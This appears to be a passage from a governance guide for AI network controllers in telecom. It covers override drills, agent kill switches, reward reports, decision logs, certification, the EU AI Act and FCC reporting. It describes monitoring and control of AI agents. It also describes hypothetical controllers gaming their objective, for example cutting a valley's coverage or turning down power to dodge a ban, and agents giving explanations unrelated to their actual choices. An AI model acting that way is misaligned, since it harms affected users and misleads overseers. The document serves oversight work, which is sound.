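How often a team should test a control depends on how often it breaks. Suppose a control fails silently once every T months on average, and a test every τ months always finds the failure, which the team repairs at once. The share of time the control is out of order is then

1 − (T/τ) × (1 − e^(−τ/T))

An emergency login that breaks once every two years on average is out of order 21% of the time with yearly tests, 6% with quarterly tests and 2% with monthly ones. A new team won't know how often its login breaks, but it can estimate this as its drill records build up.

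The schedule below is a starting point that a team can adjust once it has such records.

| When | Task | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Make test calls from places the KPIs cover badly | Failed calls, by place |
| Monthly | Stop the controller and restore a safe state, on a different shift each time | Minutes for each step |
| Monthly | Roll back a change at a test site | Minutes taken, and settings that didn't return |
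| Quarterly | Review permissions and exceptions | What the team removed, and why the rest stays |
| Quarterly | Compare the twin's predictions with measured traffic | The largest errors and their causes |
| Yearly | Stage a large failure, including loss of normal access | Everything that didn't work |
| After a surprise or a model update | Review the objective | What changed and why |

Timing each step of an override drill shows where the delay is, which recording only "override successful" would not. Suppose an alarm sounds at 02:00. The engineer notices it at 02:04, decides to stop the controller at 02:10, logs in at 02:17, revokes write access at 02:18 and has every cell awake by 02:35. A controller that acts every five minutes makes three more changes in the 18 minutes before it loses access. Logging in took seven of those minutes, and that time is easier to cut than the time spent deciding.

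The drill should also check that the equipment refuses the controller's commands. The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe* describes a kill switch from the software companies ServiceNow and Okta that blocks new token requests from agents acting beyond their scope. A token is a temporary pass, and an agent that already holds one may be able to keep working until it expires, so it makes sense to start the drill while the agent has a session open. Twelve successful drills in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

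Rolling back a change from several weeks ago is a harder and more useful drill than rolling back one from a minute ago, because other settings have had time to adapt to it.

Planned failures can expose problems that nobody would find by reading the emergency plan. Google has run company-wide disaster recovery testing exercises, called DiRT. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) recounts that only one person in the first exercise found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found the plan the next time, and Google learned that the conference line could hold only 40. Facebook's drills had never included the loss of its whole backbone, so a team should also test failures that it considers impossible. AI models may help. Terje Jensen, a security officer at the Norwegian operator Telenor, told TelecomTV that the models run software tests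 of very unlikely scenarios that a person would dismiss. Telenor is also reviewing whether its recovery plans cover the new kinds of crisis that such models could cause.

To practice without cutting off emergency calls, an operator can stage the failure in a laboratory, or in an area where other cells overlap, and agree beforehand on when to abort.

Permission reviews are easier with usage data. If the controller is allowed to change 1,140 links but changed only 280 in the last quarter, somebody should justify its access to the other 860 or remove it. Some rarely used permissions are essential, such as the right to wake every cell at once, and are safer in a separate emergency account. Exceptions and temporary permissions should expire unless someone renews them. AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the Kiro outage.

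When a controller does something unexpected, engineers should find out why the action scored well and what else would score well for the same reason. If they respond to the valley's loss of coverage only by forbidding the controller to put cell 4417 to sleep, it could still switch off the next valley's cell, or turn down 4417's power until the signal barely leaves the mast. Surprises that turn out well should get the same review, because they also show that the objective allows things its designers hadn't thought of.

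### Writing down what the objective leaves out

Such a review is much easier if somebody recorded the original reasoning. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document for this purpose that the team keeps updating for as long as the system runs. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, the intent behind the optimisation, the people and institutions it affects, the implementation, the evaluation and the maintenance. For the cell-sleep controller, the most useful entries might look like this:

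| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Metrics in the reward, and why | Power saved, because of the budget target. Traffic dropped, with a weight of 200, which engineers chose from simulations. |
| Oversight metrics outside the reward, and why | Night-time test calls. If they were in the reward, the controller could learn to serve only the test points. |
| Known failure modes | A sleeping cell drops no calls. A hard constraint keeps each area's last cell awake. |
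| Reporting cadence | Every six months |
| Update triggers | A failed test call, a closed mast or a new model version |
| Changelog | 12 November: the list of protected cells now updates whenever a mast closes. Reason: a village lost coverage. |

The oversight metrics matter most for unintended optima. In the template, the team explains why each one is not part of the reward and why they still have to monitor it, so leaving a metric out of the reward becomes a decision that a colleague can challenge.

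In the template, designers also list the outside changes they left out of the optimisation. The system can cause such changes itself, an effect Gilbert and colleagues call exogenous feedback. If a cell sleeps every night, some villagers will switch to another operator. Traffic at the cell then falls, so putting it to sleep even earlier gets a better score. The KPIs would show the low demand but not its cause.

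An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), recommends making these documents part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields, so that third parties can audit the design choices. Both papers argue for the format but don't measure whether it prevents failures. The worked examples include a chatbot, a game-playing program and a traffic controller. The format takes little effort to try, but a team can list only the omissions it has noticed, so the colleagues who choose the test measures should read the entries too.

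### A record that can reconstruct a decision

Explaining a particular decision takes a different kind of record. An event log might contain the line "23:00, cell 4417, sleep, controller 7, successful". This shows an investigator that the command ran, but not why the controller issued it. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that operators must be able to reconstruct decisions, not just know that an event occurred. He wants them to be able to show where a model came from, what data its developers trained it on, what instructions it received, which agent acted and whether that agent stayed within its permissions.

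For a network controller, that suggests the following contents:

| To find out | The record needs |
|---|---|
| What the controller was trying to do | The exact version of the objective, including weights, limits and written instructions |
| What it knew | The measurements and their times, including gaps. For an LLM agent, also every document and tool result it read. |
| What else it could have done | The alternatives it considered, with their scores |
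| What produced the choice | The version and settings of the software or model |
| Who or what allowed it | The permissions at that moment, the results of each check, and the person or policy that gave approval |
| What happened | The commands, the equipment's replies and the state of the network afterwards |

With these inputs, an engineer can rerun a conventional optimiser and get the same result. An LLM agent may produce a different result on a second run, and its supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model, so the record has to include the original output. It should also keep the agent's stated reasons separate from the evidence, because a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it chose the action.

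Storage is seldom an obstacle for slow controllers. At 50 kilobytes per decision, the 192,000 daily decisions in the earlier cell-sleep example take up 9.6 gigabytes. A controller that decides every millisecond would produce 4.3 terabytes a day. Its operator could keep full records only for a random sample of decisions and for the minutes before each alarm.

Besides helping to assign blame, these records let a team that has corrected its objective apply the new version to last month's decisions and list those that would have been different. After the valley incident, the list might reveal other villages that nobody knew had lost coverage. This works only if the controller can't edit the records and the team can still read them when the network is down. To test the records, the team can pick an old decision at random each quarter and ask an engineer who wasn't involved to explain it from them.

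### What providers can prove

TM Forum (2026) announced in June that 72% of providers believe their AI is trustworthy, but only 14% can produce evidence to prove it. The figures come from a survey that TM Forum ran with IBM's Institute for Business Value, covering 130 people who make decisions about AI at 130 operators. In *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, Newman words the second finding more narrowly, saying that 14% can produce "externally reviewable evidence". An operator with good internal records that no outsider can review may therefore fall outside the 14%.

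That share is about 18 operators, so even if the sample was random, the true figure could be from 9% to 21%. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance. But the survey asked about AI in general, so it doesn't show how many operators can account for a controller that changes the network.

TM Forum expected its survey to show that operators were deploying AI faster than they could govern it, but Newman reports that governance is roughly keeping pace. However, operators lack evidence that their systems follow the rules. Newman says this is partly because governance is handled above the level of daily operations and isn't built into the systems. IBM's Rakhee Chachra adds that regulation is associated with better risk management, but regulation may not be the cause, because operators in strictly regulated markets may differ in other ways.

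TM Forum's proposed remedy is the Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, which it announced in October 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture. TelecomTV's *What’s up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* reports that ServiceNow and AWS support it, along with ten founding operators that the article doesn't name. Operators would have to provide evidence in four areas: policy, people, process and platform controls. The article also mentions "AI trust level validations" that would let operators compare themselves and find gaps, but it doesn't define the levels.

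The certificate isn't available yet. TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026) describes a programme lasting several years and gives no date for the first certification. TeleSemana expects operators to have to document who authorises an automated decision, which controls apply, how they supervise the system, and what evidence remains when several agents act together. These requirements are sensible, and few operators seem to meet them today, but the valley controller could satisfy all of them. A named manager could have authorised it, it would have stayed within its permissions, and the record would be complete. An assessor would have to ask what the controller's objective leaves out to catch the problem.

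The companies behind the certificate also stand to gain from it. ServiceNow sells a product for governing AI, and AWS is a founding member of the alliance around that product, according to The Paypers. Accenture advises companies on introducing AI, and its head of responsible AI has joined the board of TM Forum's AI and data programme. TM Forum cites the gap found in its own survey as a reason for the certificate. TM Forum and Mauritius Telecom are developing a related scheme that combines criteria for security and trust with "token-based monetisation", meaning ways to charge for the use of AI models (TM Forum, 2026).

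The criteria may be sound despite these interests, and the companies that build such systems know a lot about how they fail. But a buyer should find out whether the assessor also sells the remedies, and whether an operator can pass without buying a sponsor's product.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III says include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. That infrastructure can include public telecom networks, cloud services and data centres, but it isn't clear which network controllers count as safety components.

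The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that can leave a valley without emergency calls seems to meet the second condition. But the Act's explanatory recitals describe these components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people and aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. One example is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre.

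| System | Is it likely to be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Rule-based cell sleep, with rules that engineers wrote | Probably not, because the Act's definition of AI excludes simple rule-following software |
| Learned routing controller | Unclear: its failure can cut off emergency calls, but the network needs routing to function |
| AI-based runtime guard that protects emergency coverage | More likely, because protection is its purpose |
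| AI used only for cybersecurity | No, according to the recitals |

On this reading, the guard could be subject to stricter rules than the controller it supervises. That would be odd, and an operator should get legal advice before relying on this reading. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, and this exemption might cover an agent that collects data for an engineer's diagnosis.

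Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They also need to be aware of automation bias. A stop function must halt the system in a safe state, so a pause that leaves the valley's cell in sleep mode probably wouldn't be enough. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Other articles require trained overseers with the authority to intervene, and automatic event logs, which the operator must generally keep for at least six months. A log that meets the legal minimum may still lack the detail needed to reconstruct a decision.

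These duties were due to start in August 2026, the date still given in TM Forum's June announcement, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and that the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. The 2024 text also exempts systems already in service when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A controller that an operator installs in early 2027 may therefore stay outside the rules for years.

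In the United States, by contrast, telecom reporting rules apply to an outage whether a person or a controller caused it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long required operators to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect at least 900,000 user minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the duration in minutes. An operator has two hours from discovering the outage to notify the FCC and 30 days to submit a final report. An operator that can't reconstruct its controller's decisions will struggle to explain the cause by then.

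An unintended optimum can stay below that threshold. Under the FCC's method for mobile networks, an operator multiplies the number of disabled sites by its average number of users per site. With an average of 1,500 users, one site that is off for six hours counts as 540,000 user minutes, so the valley could lose service every night without triggering this reporting requirement.

Another set of FCC rules, adopted in 2013, applies to companies that carry emergency calls to the centres that answer them. Each year, these companies must certify whether they have checked that critical circuits take physically separate routes, and whether they have tagged those circuits so that nobody accidentally moves them onto the same route between checks. A controller that reroutes circuits could undo that separation the day after a check, unless it lacks permission to move any tagged circuit.
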